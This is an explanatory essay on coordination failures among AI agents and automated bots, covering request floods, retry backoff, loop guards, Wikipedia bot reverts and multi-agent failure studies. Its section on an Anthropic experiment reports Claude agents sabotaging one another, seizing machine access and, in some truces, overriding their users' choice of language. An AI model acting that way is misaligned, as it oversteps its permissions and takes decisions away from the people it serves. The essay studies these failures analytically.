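An agent without a rule for waiting can flood a system with requests even if it never talks to another agent. Anthropic asked agents to manage queues of jobs for a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that tried to submit their jobs 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

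Each agent has a reason to ask often. Suppose places in a queue open at unpredictable moments and each goes to the next agent to ask. An agent that asks 30 times a second will get about 30 of every 31 places if its only rival asks once a second. If the rival also asks 30 times a second, each gets half the places, just as they would if both asked once a second, but the system has to handle 30 times as many requests.

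Refusing requests can also use up capacity needed to run jobs. Suppose a system can perform 1,000 operations a second, a job takes 100 operations, and answering a request takes one. If 30 agents each ask once a second, the system has 970 operations left and can complete 9.7 jobs a second. If they each ask 30 times a second, it has 100 operations left and can complete only one. Anthropic does not report how many jobs a less crowded queue would have accepted, so the system's limited bandwidth may explain some of the shortfall in its experiment.

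During the AWS outage, engineers had to step in to limit a similar flood of requests. A well-designed queue can limit requests automatically by giving each program a time to retry, or by notifying it when a place opens so it doesn't have to check.

### Identical agents make identical choices

Agents built on the same model are likely to collide because they often make the same choice in the same situation. In an early version of another Anthropic experiment, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same time. Each had to name a branch, which is a separate line of work in a shared code repository, and 18 chose "mvp-game-loop". The chance that two agents picked at random from the 30 had both chosen that name is (18 × 17) ÷ (30 × 29), or about 35 per cent. If each agent had picked a name at random from a list of 1,000, any two would have had a 0.1 per cent chance of matching.

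The similarity extends well beyond names. When Anthropic asked agents to write short fiction on any subject, several agents across several runs called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In another experiment, each agent had to build something impressive, and over half chose either a program that renders images by tracing rays of light or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could communicate.

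Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents can agree on rules for sharing a resource, but adds that its success depends on the agents' instructions and on how inclined the model is to collaborate. The experiment with the impressive projects supports this caution, since those agents could communicate but still duplicated each other's work. For branch names, it is simpler to have the software add each agent's identification number, which makes every name different without discussion.

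### Waiting for a random time

Agents that compete for time on a shared resource usually avoid conflicts by each waiting for a random period. Suppose 80 agents want the same resource, time is divided into slots, and an attempt succeeds only if no other agent tries in the same slot. If all 80 try in the next slot, they all fail. If each then waits exactly ten slots before retrying, they all fail again, as the two telephone features in Zave's example did when their timers matched.

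If each agent instead picks one of *S* slots at random, it succeeds when none of the other 79 picks the same slot, which has probability (1 − 1/*S*)⁷⁹.

| Slots to choose from | Chance that an agent succeeds | Expected successes among 80 agents | Average wait if a slot lasts one second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | under 1 second |
| 80 | 0.37 | about 30 | 40 seconds |
| 800 | 0.91 | about 72 | nearly 7 minutes |
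| 8,000 | 0.99 | about 79 | over an hour |

Spreading the agents more widely reduces collisions but makes everyone wait longer. A moderate range is often better, with agents that fail trying again. With 80 slots in each round, about 50 agents remain after the first round, 23 after the second, 6 after the third and fewer than one, on average, after the fourth. These four rounds take 320 slots, while a single round of 800 slots still leaves seven or eight agents without success.

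An agent seldom has a count of the others waiting, so it can't set the right range for its random wait in advance. A common method, used in early Ethernet networks, is to double the range after each failed attempt. With 80 agents, almost none succeed while the range is small, but it soon becomes wide enough for all of them. The wait must still be random within that range, because if every agent waits exactly one second, then two, then four, they stay in step and collide each time.

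The random number should come from ordinary software, not the language model. If the agents choose their own slots and 60 per cent pick the same one, as with the branch names, 48 of the 80 agents would collide. If the other 32 spread evenly at random over 80 slots, about 21 would succeed, compared with 30 if everyone had chosen at random. Widening the range to 800 slots raises this to only about 31, because the 48 still choose the same slot. Asking a model to "wait a random time" may therefore help little unless it calls a program to generate the number.

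If agents submit jobs faster than the system can process them, spreading out the requests with random delays shortens the pile-ups, but the queue keeps growing because the delays don't add capacity.

### Marking automatic messages

Email programs have faced reply loops for decades, for example when two people on holiday both have automatic replies switched on. RFC 3834, an internet standard from 2004, recommends that a program mark each automatic reply with the header line "Auto-Submitted: auto-replied" and never automatically answer a message marked this way. It also recommends that a personal auto-responder send the same reply to the same person no more than once in seven days.

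The mark works only if the sender adds it and the recipient checks for it. An agent that writes from an ordinary email account may send messages that look like a person's. The program that passes mail to a language model may also leave out the header lines, in which case the model never receives the mark. Even when the rule works, it is too strict for agents that are supposed to correspond, because it would stop useful replies as well as useless ones.

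Chat platforms can mark messages more reliably because they know which accounts belong to bots. OpenClaw's *Bot loop protection* explains how the program now uses these marks on services such as Discord, Slack and Telegram. By default, if two bots exchange more than 20 messages in 60 seconds, OpenClaw suppresses their exchange for another 60 seconds. This should end a simple chain of replies, because a dropped message gets no answer, but an agent with a scheduled job could start the conversation again.

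OpenClaw previously claimed that the guard prevents bots from replying to each other indefinitely, but now acknowledges that slower exchanges can continue. A pair that stays at the limit of 20 messages a minute could exchange 28,800 a day. The guard might also have allowed the relay between Ash and Flux, depending on how quickly they wrote.

The limit has other gaps. It applies to each pair of bots, so three bots passing messages in a circle spread them over three allowances. On Telegram, a message that a bot posts in a channel's name doesn't list a bot as its author, so the limit never applies to two bots that post only this way. OpenClaw relies on separate filters to keep an agent from answering its own messages. Flux's confusion about its supposed twin shows why an agent needs a dependable way to recognise what it wrote.

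### Counting the steps in a chain

Another safeguard is a hop count, a number that goes up each time a system passes a message on. When the number reaches a limit, the next system discards the message. Mail servers do this by counting the lines that earlier servers added to the message, and the general email standard suggests a limit of at least 100.

Hop counts suit systems that forward the same message, but a reply is normally a new message, and its count starts at zero unless the software copies the old count over. A limit on the length of a chain also does not limit the number of branches. If every message triggers two more, a limit of 16 steps still allows 65,536 messages in the last step alone.

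Amazon applies the same idea to Lambda, an AWS service that runs a customer's code whenever a chosen event occurs. A customer might write a function that runs when a message arrives in a queue, and mistakenly have it send its result to the same queue. Each result would start the function again, and the customer would pay for every run. Since 2023, AWS has attached a count to such chains and stopped a function after about 16 runs in the same chain. The count works only if each service in the chain passes it on. At launch, AWS could not detect a loop that ran through its DynamoDB database. A customer whose function is meant to call itself many times has to turn the protection off.

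### Budgets and other limits

A budget limits the time, tokens or money that agents can use, regardless of what they say. This makes it the most dependable way to end a conversation, as long as ordinary software enforces it and the agents can't raise it. Nothing in their instructions stopped Ratliff's agents, which kept going until his prepaid credit ran out.

However, a budget applies equally to useful work and chatter. After the $30 ran out, Ratliff and his technical adviser gave each agent a limited number of turns in later meetings, and the agents often wasted them on compliments. A limit can also cut off valuable work just before it is complete. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends that a loop in which one agent produces work and another checks it have a maximum number of attempts and a plan for when they run out, such as asking a person or returning the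 best version with a warning.

Anthropic calls a related problem among agents that share a store of notes "reactive loops". One agent writes a finding, a second adds a follow-up, and the first responds, but the group gets no closer to an answer. Besides a time budget, Anthropic suggests stopping after several rounds without new findings, or having one agent decide when the answer is good enough.

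Both alternatives depend on someone judging the content. Ash and Flux kept producing something new, including their coordination protocol, so a rule that waited for new ideas to run out might not have stopped them. An agent that decides when to finish needs clear criteria. Anthropic warns that a checking agent told only to judge whether the work is good will approve almost anything. When a group of agents answers the same message, OpenClaw ends the discussion when every agent passes, or otherwise after four rounds or 32 turns.

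A budget also limits only the resource it measures. The two background programs that Ash started could run without calling the language model, so they would use processing time but no tokens. Stopping Ash at its token limit would have left both programs running. To stop them, the owner would need a limit on the machine, such as a maximum running time for every process an agent starts.

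## What happens when agents on one resource get conflicting instructions?

Limits on messages, time and money stop agents that have nothing useful left to do, but they don't resolve conflicts between agents that still have work to do. If two agents have instructions to keep the same page or program in different states, each will undo the other's work by following its instructions. Wikipedia keeps a public record of every edit its bots make, which provides evidence of how often this happens. An experiment in which Anthropic gave three copies of one model incompatible tasks provides evidence of how severe these conflicts can become.

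### Ten years of reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's volunteers run bots, programs that edit articles automatically, for chores such as correcting spelling, removing vandalism and maintaining links. In *Even Good Bots Fight* (2016), Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues looked for conflict among 1,549 of these bots in thirteen language editions, using data from roughly Wikipedia's first ten years, starting in 2001.

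The researchers measured conflict by counting reverts, edits that restore an earlier version of an article. After every edit, they calculated the article's hash, a short code that is practically unique to its text. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier text. If an article goes through versions A, B and C and then returns to A, the editor who restored A counts as having reverted the editor who wrote B, because B was the first change to A. The method works in any language, and nobody has to read the article.

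| Language edition | Average reverts of other bots, per bot | Reverts between bots per 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| German | 24 | 4 |
| English | 105 | 2 |
| Arabic | 162 | 11 |
| Portuguese | 185 | 6 |

The averages per bot mostly reflect how busy the bots were. Portuguese bots reverted each other nearly eight times as often per bot as German ones, but only about one and a half times as often per edit. Human editors of English Wikipedia reverted each other three times on average, but their rate per 1,000 edits was 79, roughly forty times the bots' rate.

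Tsvetkova and colleagues acknowledge that reverts were a small part of the bots' work, but they were more concerned that bots meant to help the same encyclopedia undid each other's edits at all, and in both directions. In 46 per cent of the pairs on the English edition where one bot had reverted another, the second had also reverted the first, compared with 9 per cent for pairs of people. Reverts between bots were typically a month apart, and some exchanges went on for years.

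Most of this activity came from bots that maintained links between language editions, such as the link from the English article on Estonia to the French one. The same few bots did most of the reverting in every edition, often on the same articles. Tsvetkova and colleagues suggest that the editions had slightly different naming rules, and that the bots' owners had no formal way to coordinate. If so, the deployment difference was in the local conventions that similar bots encountered.

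### Maintenance that looks like conflict

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, disputed the claim that most of these reverts were conflicts, which had surprised them after more than ten years each of taking part in Wikipedia. English Wikipedia also has some coordination, since a committee must approve each bot's task before the bot may edit articles. Geiger and Halfaker collected new data from seven language editions up to the end of 2016, found 561,936 cases of one bot reverting another in an article, and examined samples in context.

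One case involved Wikipedia's article on relations between Japan and the United States. Wikipedia keeps alternative titles as redirects, one-line pages that send readers to the current title. When someone renames an article, its older redirects point to the old title, which is now a redirect itself, so a bot updates them to point straight to the article.

| Date | What a person did | What the redirect then pointed to |
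|---|---|---|
| July 2008 | Gave the title a long dash without spaces | The title without spaces |
| February 2009 | Added spaces around the dash | The title with spaces, after an edit by Xqbot |
| Seven months later | Removed the spaces | The title without spaces, after an edit by DarknessBot |

DarknessBot's edit restored the exact text from July 2008, so it counts as a revert of Xqbot when hashes are compared. Yet the two bots used the same code for this task, and either would have made the same edits in the other's place. If there was a disagreement, it was between the people who renamed the article, and both cited Wikipedia's style guide, which changes over time. The last renaming also led to 24 similar edits to other redirects within minutes, so one decision about two spaces added 25 reverts to the count.

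Links between language editions can produce the same pattern. When an English article was renamed, bots updated the links to it in the other editions. If the article later got its old title back, bots changed the links again. On any page that nobody else had edited in the meantime, the second change would restore the earlier version and count as a revert. This could also explain why the same bots and articles turned up across the editions, which Tsvetkova and colleagues took as support for the idea that conventions clashed.

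The timing of the reverts fits this explanation. Half of them came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. In 93.9 per cent of cases, the bot whose edit was undone never reverted the other bot on that article. Only about 1.5 per cent of the reverts came from pairs that reverted each other more than twice on one page.

These figures can be reconciled with the finding that 46 per cent of English pairs reverted each other in both directions, because the two studies count differently. Geiger and Halfaker looked for a revert in return on the same article, while Tsvetkova and colleagues combined all the articles on which two bots had met. Suppose two maintenance bots meet on five articles, each article has one revert, and which bot arrives last is random. The probability that the same bot arrives last every time is 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6 per cent. The other 94 per cent of such pairs would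 be counted as reverting each other, although neither bot ever responded to a revert by the other.

### The conflicts that remained

To estimate how many of the reverts were real conflict, Geiger and Halfaker sorted them by the short summaries that bots attach to their edits, and checked random samples by hand. Repairs to redirects and to links between languages made up 95.8 per cent. Another 3.5 per cent were known fights, reverts that fitted no category, or reverts with the word "revert" in their summary, so Geiger and Halfaker put conflict at no more than 4 per cent. The share fell to about 0.5 per cent when they counted only possible conflicts in which two bots had repeatedly reverted each other on one page, with each revert coming within 180 days.

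These estimates have weaknesses. A summary records what a developer meant a bot to do, which may differ from what the bot did. For example, one faulty bot kept reporting that it was rescuing sources while it deleted parts of them. Halfaker also worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia.

The two studies also cover different years. In 2013, Wikipedia moved its links between languages to a central database called Wikidata, and a bot named Addbot spent twenty days removing the old links, with the community's approval. The earlier study does not include that year, which accounts for about 41 per cent of the English reverts in Geiger and Halfaker's data. But even if all the possible conflicts in English had happened in other years, they would make up only about 5 per cent of the reverts in those years. Tsvetkova and colleagues also believed that the fighting had ended with the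 move to Wikidata, so the two teams agree more about the present than about the past.

Some conflicts were real, such as the one between Mathbot and FrescoBot over link format. Mathbot, which maintained lists of mathematical topics, wrote links in a longer form than necessary. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored the long form at its next daily update. This continued from April 2010 to October 2012, with 41 reverts, before anyone noticed. Both forms displayed the same words to readers. Both bots did what their developers intended, so the failure came from their interaction.

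An implementation error caused a faster conflict in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to repair dead links in references, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT restored the missing part, and CyberBot II deleted it again. The two bots made 41 reverts on one page in four days and 396 in total across 15 pages.

In the clearest case of conflicting instructions, two Wikipedia bots repeatedly reversed each other's edits. In August 2009, Wikipedians decided to move articles from the category "Super NES games" to one with the console's full name. An administrator instructed Cydebot to make the change but forgot to edit a page that RussBot relied on, which still gave the short name as correct. Cydebot moved the articles, RussBot moved them back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer ended the reversals by removing the outdated instruction. There is no sign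 that either bot's code or permissions changed between the administrator's instruction and this fix, which is good evidence that the mismatch caused the reversals.

In every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker examined, Wikipedians had already found and resolved the problem. Each bot has an owner who must respond to complaints, and any administrator can block a bot that malfunctions. People can still take a long time to agree. A dispute about whether Mathbot's lists should link directly to redirects took two months and 17,500 words of discussion.

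### Three agents and one program

Anthropic's account of its experiment describes no comparable rules. Anthropic started three copies of the same Claude model in Claude Code, each on its own virtual machine. A fourth machine held a backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, written in Python. Each agent had to migrate this backend to a different language: Rust, Go or TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 for each model.

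Whichever model they were built on, the agents quickly assumed that the others were saboteurs. They protected their own versions and sabotaged the others'. Each hostile act gave the others a reason to respond, as happens between two tit-for-tat players after a mistake, but these agents also used increasingly aggressive measures. Mathbot and FrescoBot had repeated the same small edits for two and a half years without escalating, because their code had no step for inferring why an edit had disappeared.

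Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes:

| Outcome | How the episode ended |
|---|---|
| Force | One agent took away the others' access |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to take part any longer |
| Truce | All the agents agreed on a resolution, by standing down or in some other way |
| Not settled | The agents reached none of these within four hours |

Most episodes with the two oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or remained unsettled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 reached a settlement within two hours. Mythos 5 had the highest rate, with a truce in 98 per cent of its 120 episodes.

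In many of the truces, the agents recognised that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They wrote apologies in the project's files, removed their sabotage and asked for a person to step in. Anthropic thinks the older models failed because they did not consider the other agents' goals. This explanation fits the agents' written reasoning, but the experiment did not test it separately.

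The 98 per cent figure describes how the episodes ended, which can hide what happened earlier. Anthropic counted some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 as truces even though one agent had first won by force, then given up its victory and agreed to a truce. On a server with real customers, a lockout could do damage well before any truce. Anthropic warns that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating and may take forceful action sooner.

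The figure also doesn't measure how often agents fight in ordinary use. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, points out that the researchers deliberately assigned conflicting tasks and gave the agents full control of the machines. It argues that these conditions seldom occur together. Anthropic says that behaviour in a real deployment inspired the design, but it doesn't describe that case.

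### Truces that overrode the users

In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the conflict by comparing how well the application performed in each language, with the winner keeping the program. In the example Anthropic quotes, the Rust agent reasoned that Rust would probably win and called its proposal "self-serving but genuinely principled". It also looked for measures that would seem neutral enough for the others to accept. The Go and TypeScript agents conceded and gave up on their users' instructions.

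According to *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?*, the delegation failed even though the truce succeeded, because two of the three users did not get what they had asked for. That is a little unfair to the agents, because if the program could exist in only one language, two users would have been disappointed however the conflict ended.

The stronger objection is that the agents made a decision that belonged to the users, and chose the criterion themselves. Suppose one user wanted Go because the company's programmers know it. A Rust version that runs twice as fast would be little use to the company, but a performance contest would never show this. In the dispute over Mathbot's lists, by contrast, the people who disagreed argued about their reasons and made the decision themselves.

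A contest is still better than continued sabotage, but the agents could have stopped after the comparison and asked a person to choose, using the results as a guide. They may not even have needed a winner, because the instructions were incompatible only as long as all three versions had to replace the same running program. According to the commentary, the agents wrote a version in each of the three languages for the contest, so each user could perhaps have had a separate copy.

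Anthropic counts it as a truce both when agents stood down and asked for a person and when they handed over the program after a contest. It doesn't give the exact number of contests, so readers can't tell how many of the truces in the 98 per cent left the choice to the users and how many took it from them.

### What a control run would need to vary

The three assignments differed essentially in one word, the name of the target language, but replacing "Rust" with "Go" makes two tasks incompatible. The number of words changed is therefore a poor measure of how far two instructions differ, and the sabotage should not be attributed to a minor difference between the assignments.

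Other features of the set-up may have mattered as much. One agent noted in its reasoning that it had root access, which means complete control of a machine, including other users' accounts. The agents also began without knowing about each other, and Anthropic mentions no owner with the authority to choose a language. Anthropic doesn't report changing any of these conditions, so the results can't show which were necessary.

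When the experiment varied the model but kept the same tasks and the same kind of access, conflicts between agents built on the oldest models mostly ended in force or deadlock, while those between Mythos 5 agents nearly always ended in a truce. Conflicting instructions and broad permissions therefore don't determine the outcome by themselves. But agents began by retaliating whichever model they were built on, so the conflict probably starts because of the set-up or something all the Claude models have in common.

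The fight between RussBot and Cydebot is roughly comparable. Those bots also had conflicting instructions, but each had a narrow task and neither could lock the other out. Their fight did no harm beyond moving some articles back and forth between two categories. Perhaps conflicting instructions start such fights and permissions determine how much damage they do. The comparison can't establish this, because simple bots differ from language-model agents in many other ways.

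A proper test would change the conditions of Anthropic's experiment and leave the rest alone:

| Change to the set-up | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| One agent works alone | How often a model finishes the migration when nobody interferes |
| All three agents get the same target language | Whether sharing the program is enough to start a fight |
| Agents can edit the program but can't change each other's access | How much of the harm depends on broad permissions |
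| The instructions mention the other agents | Whether the suspicion of sabotage comes from not knowing about them |
| The instructions name an owner who can choose the language | Whether agents ask for a decision before they retaliate |

The run with a single target language would be especially informative. Three agents all translating the program into Rust could still overwrite each other's files, and each might suspect sabotage. If they fought as often as before, the cause would be giving several agents the same program without telling them they shared it, rather than the conflicting word in their instructions.

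Researchers testing narrower permissions would have to count attempts at retaliation as well as final outcomes. If no agent can remove another's access, the share of episodes that end by force will fall to zero even if the agents are just as hostile. Counting attempts would also be a better measure for Mythos 5, whose truce rate is already 98 per cent and has little room to rise.

Changing one condition at a time could also miss effects that depend on a combination of conditions. For example, naming an owner might help only if agents can't lock each other out before the owner replies. Researchers could test every combination of three conditions: the same or different languages, broad or narrow permissions, and a named owner or none. Running 120 episodes of each of the eight versions would take 960 episodes per model. If about half the episodes in each version involved retaliation, chance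 alone could easily produce a gap of up to 13 percentage points between two versions. Comparing all 480 episodes with an owner to the 480 without one would reduce this margin to about 6 points.

Such a test might find several necessary conditions, as there were at Knight Capital. Removing any one of them would then prevent the sabotage, so an organisation could choose the one it controls most easily. It may have little control over the wording of instructions, because users who don't know about each other will write their own, but it can usually decide in advance what each agent has permission to change.

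## How often does the set-up cause failure in teams of language-model agents?

Anthropic gave its three migrating agents tasks that could not all succeed, but most teams of language-model agents share a goal. One agent might plan a program, a second write it and a third test it, following roles and rules that a developer chose in advance. Such teams often fail, and several research groups have sorted the failures by type. The category closest to "set-up" accounts for 3.5 to 44 per cent of failures, depending on the study. The studies count different things, and none of these figures measures the share of failures that a different set-up would have prevented.

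### Fourteen ways to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, developed MAST, a classification of failures that many later studies use. They collected traces, the written records of everything a team's agents said and did, from seven open-source systems, each working on the kind of task it was built for. Six of the systems failed on between 41 and 87 per cent of their tasks. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, cite this range as the failure rate in production, but it comes from benchmarks run with GPT-4o and Claude 3, which are now old models.

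The researchers drew their list of faults from the traces rather than starting with faults they expected. Annotators read more than 150 traces from five of the systems, wrote a short label for each fault they noticed, and compared labels until further traces added nothing new. Three annotators then tested the definitions on five traces at a time. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. They scored 0.24 in the first round. After they rewrote, split and merged the definitions, they scored 0.92 and 0.84 on fresh traces, an average of 0.88.

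OpenAI's o1 model labelled the remaining traces, so the published shares depend largely on its labels. In a check apparently covering only five traces, its labels matched the human annotators' 94 per cent of the time. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77. It is lower because most faults are absent from most traces, so random labels at the same rates would still match about 74 per cent of the time. The model found 77 per cent of the faults the annotators had marked, and about one in six of the faults it reported were ones they had not marked.

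The version of April 2025 gives these shares:

| Group | Failure modes |
|---|---|
| Specification issues, 41.8% | Repeating steps (17.1%), disobeying the task (11.0%), not recognising when to stop (9.8%), losing the conversation history (3.3%), disobeying a role (0.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents, 36.9% | Acting against one's own reasoning (14.0%), not asking for clarification (11.6%), drifting off the task (7.2%), restarting the conversation (2.3%), withholding information (1.7%), ignoring another agent (0.2%) |
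| Task verification, 21.3% | Stopping too early (7.8%), checking too little or not at all (6.8%), checking incorrectly (6.7%) |

These percentages are shares of labels, not of failed runs, and one trace can have several labels. They are consistent with a total of 601 labels, or about three per trace.

The figures differ between versions of the paper, and even within the April version. Another diagram in that version shows the three groups at 37.2, 31.4 and 31.4 per cent, while the October 2025 version has them at 44.2, 32.3 and 23.5 per cent. Specification is the largest group each time, but its lead over misalignment ranges from 5 to 12 percentage points.

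The shares also depend on which systems the researchers sampled. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) argues that three of the failure modes (repeating steps, losing the history and restarting the conversation) do not arise when each agent keeps its own context. Those three make up 23 per cent of the April labels. The argument is doubtful for repeated steps, because the OpenClaw agent that kept answering the same email had its own memory. But a sample of systems whose agents are more independent would probably produce a different ranking.

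### What developers report

Another way to estimate base rates is to count reported problems. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* covers 944 closed reports from 21 popular projects. The largest category, at 22.0 per cent, is orchestration and execution (getting agents to run and hand over work in the right order). In one report, a program that should have run several agents in sequence stopped after the first. Memory and state problems make up 14.7 per cent, and requests for new features 13.2 per cent. Implementation issues, which come from incorrect or incomplete code and include errors in execution logic, make up 10.6 per cent, or about 100 reports. Only 3.5 per cent, about 33 reports, concern the environment or configuration.

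That last figure probably understates the importance of configuration. The researchers recorded each problem's category and solution separately, and adjusting the configuration was among the most common solutions. Developers may therefore have solved some problems categorised as orchestration by changing a setting.

A language model picked out the reports that concerned multi-agent problems, and a person then checked only those. Judging by the published counts, the model missed 20 of the 102 that people had identified in a trial on 500 reports. About a fifth of the reports in that trial qualified, compared with 4 per cent of the full collection, so the final selection was probably much stricter. Nobody knows how many runs went well without a report, so these percentages can't be turned into a failure rate.

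### Why a label is not a cause

Despite its name, the MAST group "specification issues" may include failures that the set-up did not cause. Some are cases in which a team did not follow its task. Cemri and colleagues give four possible reasons for this: a poor division of roles, a vague request, a model that misinterpreted the request, and a model that interpreted it correctly but did not comply. Only the first two are part of the set-up.

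In one case, the researchers tested whether the wording of the request caused the failure. They asked ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company, to write a standard version of the word game Wordle with a daily five-letter word. Its program chose from a small fixed list. The researchers then explicitly asked for a random new word each day and no fixed word bank. ChatDev still used a fixed list and introduced new errors. Vague wording was therefore not the only cause, and may not have been a cause at all.

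A single failure can also be fixed in several ways. In another trace, a supervising agent told a second agent to log in to a phone app with an email address. The app's documentation explained that the "username" was a phone number. The second agent had opened the documentation but did not tell the supervisor this, the supervisor did not ask, and the login kept failing. Cemri and colleagues use this as their example of withheld information, but a question from the supervisor would also have solved the problem, and a field called "phone number" might have prevented it.

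A label is better evidence of a cause if it appears more often in failures than in successes. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, made this comparison for debates, in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Of 7,300 attempts at a task, 3,543 ended in a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those had lasted more than one round. Among these longer failed debates, 94.9 per cent included a failure to recover from an error, and 83.4 per cent included a fault in how the group reached agreement. The high first figure is partly to be expected, because a debate that ends in a wrong answer has almost by definition failed to correct an error.

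The successful debates are more revealing. Of 500 that ended correctly, 91.2 per cent also contained at least one error. The table compares successes with failures after an adjustment for the mix of tasks, so its figures differ slightly from those for all 3,211:

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
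| Recovery | 37% | 94% |
| Consensus | 51% | 93% |
| Coordination | 14% | 53% |
| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Keeping a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Among 100 successful and 100 failed debates, reasoning errors would occur in 35 of each group, so finding one would not help an engineer tell whether a debate had failed. Early agreement would occur in 71 of the failures and 20 of the successes, so 78 per cent of the debates containing it would be failures. Individual errors were most common in the first round, while consensus errors increased in the second, after the agents had read each other's answers.

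Even this contrast does not prove that early agreement causes failure, because a question with a tempting wrong answer could lead a group both to agree quickly and to fail. To test for causation, researchers have to change one condition and run the same tasks again.

### Changing one thing at a time

Pitre and colleagues tested how several features of a team affect its failure rate. Giving agents a search tool had the largest effect, reducing the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent on two sets of questions that require several facts. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. The larger teams made fewer reasoning errors but more often suppressed a correct minority answer. Explicit roles had no detectable effect. A hierarchy made teams switch between answers less often but did not reduce their failure rate.

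A search tool is a single connection in a team's configuration, and an expired password could break it, so the result shows how much can depend on one small part of the set-up. It also makes other comparisons between teams harder to interpret. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov draw on a 2026 paper by Ao and colleagues, who argue that if two team layouts also differ in their tools or context, a better score may come from extra information rather than better coordination.

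Anthropic asked 45 cooperating agents to look for security flaws in 15 software projects. The team found 266, while agents working independently found 21. But the team used about four times as many tokens, and roughly half of those 266 flaws were outside the directories the independent agents had to search. Within those directories, the two groups found a similar number of flaws per token.

Nechepurenko and Shuvalov tried to isolate the effect of coordination by giving five team layouts the same model, tools, prompt template and limit on the length of each answer. Each layout forecast the outcomes of 100 questions from a prediction market. Five layouts make ten pairs, so a standard correction for multiple comparisons lowers the usual 5 per cent significance threshold to 0.5 per cent for each pair. No pair differed significantly at that threshold. A test with 100 questions can miss moderate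 differences, so this result doesn't show that the layouts are equally good.

Cemri and colleagues had more success with two changes to ChatDev, tested with the same model and user requests. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate by 9.4 percentage points, and an added check of each program against its overall purpose raised it by 15.6 points. They describe the improvements in their case studies as statistically significant. However, both figures are consistent with a set of 32 tasks. If that was the number, the gains amount to three and five more working programs, and the smaller one could easily be luck. Roles may also matter more in a simulated company, where each agent has a different job, than in a debate where all answer the same question.

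### Message formats and divided information

A team of agents can fail before it starts work if its model does not reliably produce the message format the system requires. *MASLab* (2025) examined AgentVerse, a system in which a model first has to list a set number of team members in an exact format. With a relatively small Qwen model, formatting errors accounted for 57 per cent of failures on a set of mathematics problems, 53 per cent on a broader test of knowledge and about 22 per cent on a set of difficult science questions. The team gave no final answer in these cases, so the formatting errors probably caused the failures. The paper singled out AgentVerse as an outlier, so the percentages do not describe agent teams in general, but they show that replacing the model can break a team even when its code and prompts stay the same.

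A setting can also change the format in which a model calls software functions. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) describes a benchmark in which single models had to call several functions. Errors in the number of calls averaged about 77.5 with the models' dedicated function-calling mode, compared with 21 with ordinary prompts. The dedicated mode is supposed to produce cleaner output, so a developer could reasonably have switched it on without expecting more errors. Evidence on teams is still thin, as only two of the 27 papers reviewed focus mainly on coordination between agents.

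Dividing information between agents can be enough to make a team fail. Anthropic had groups of four agents choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but individual agents also held facts that should have led the group to choose the better one. Groups built on Mythos 5 chose correctly in about 85 per cent of 400 episodes, and groups built on the other models in 17 to 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly, so testing one agent this way would not have shown a developer how often the groups fail.

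One unreliable source can also lower a team's performance. In a related experiment, an agent made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody told the agent that a scout might be unreliable, but the reports overlapped enough for it to notice contradictions. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62 per cent, while Mythos 5's stayed near 85 per cent.

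### Three prompts for building a game

In a larger experiment, Anthropic varied the prompt, the model and the size of the team. Between 10 and 80 agents had 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. In the baseline prompt, Anthropic told the agents to form teams and work together. A second prompt specified the types of team, such as programming, art and play-testing. A third made one agent the chief executive and had the others take assignments from it. The choice of prompt made little difference. All the versions produced bad games, which did not run at human speed and had incomprehensible interfaces.

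How well the agents combined their work depended heavily on the model and the number of agents. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests (proposed changes to the shared code) that the agents merged into the main version. As teams grew from 10 to 80 agents, this share fell steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Teams of 80 built on these models opened 876 and 980 pull requests but closed few of them. Newer models merged most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did so largely because each agent kept to its own files, and only Sonnet 5 combined a high merge rate with a good deal of shared work.

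Adding agents to a team can cause failures even if every agent behaves as before. Suppose a change has an independent 1 per cent chance of clashing with each other agent's work. The probability that it avoids all clashes is 0.99⁹, or 91 per cent, in a team of ten, but 0.99⁷⁹, or 45 per cent, in a team of 80.

The finding about prompts is weaker than the finding about models. All the games went poorly, so any benefit from a better prompt would have been hard to see. Anthropic also averaged the merge rates over the three prompts, so readers can't see how much the wording affected coordination.

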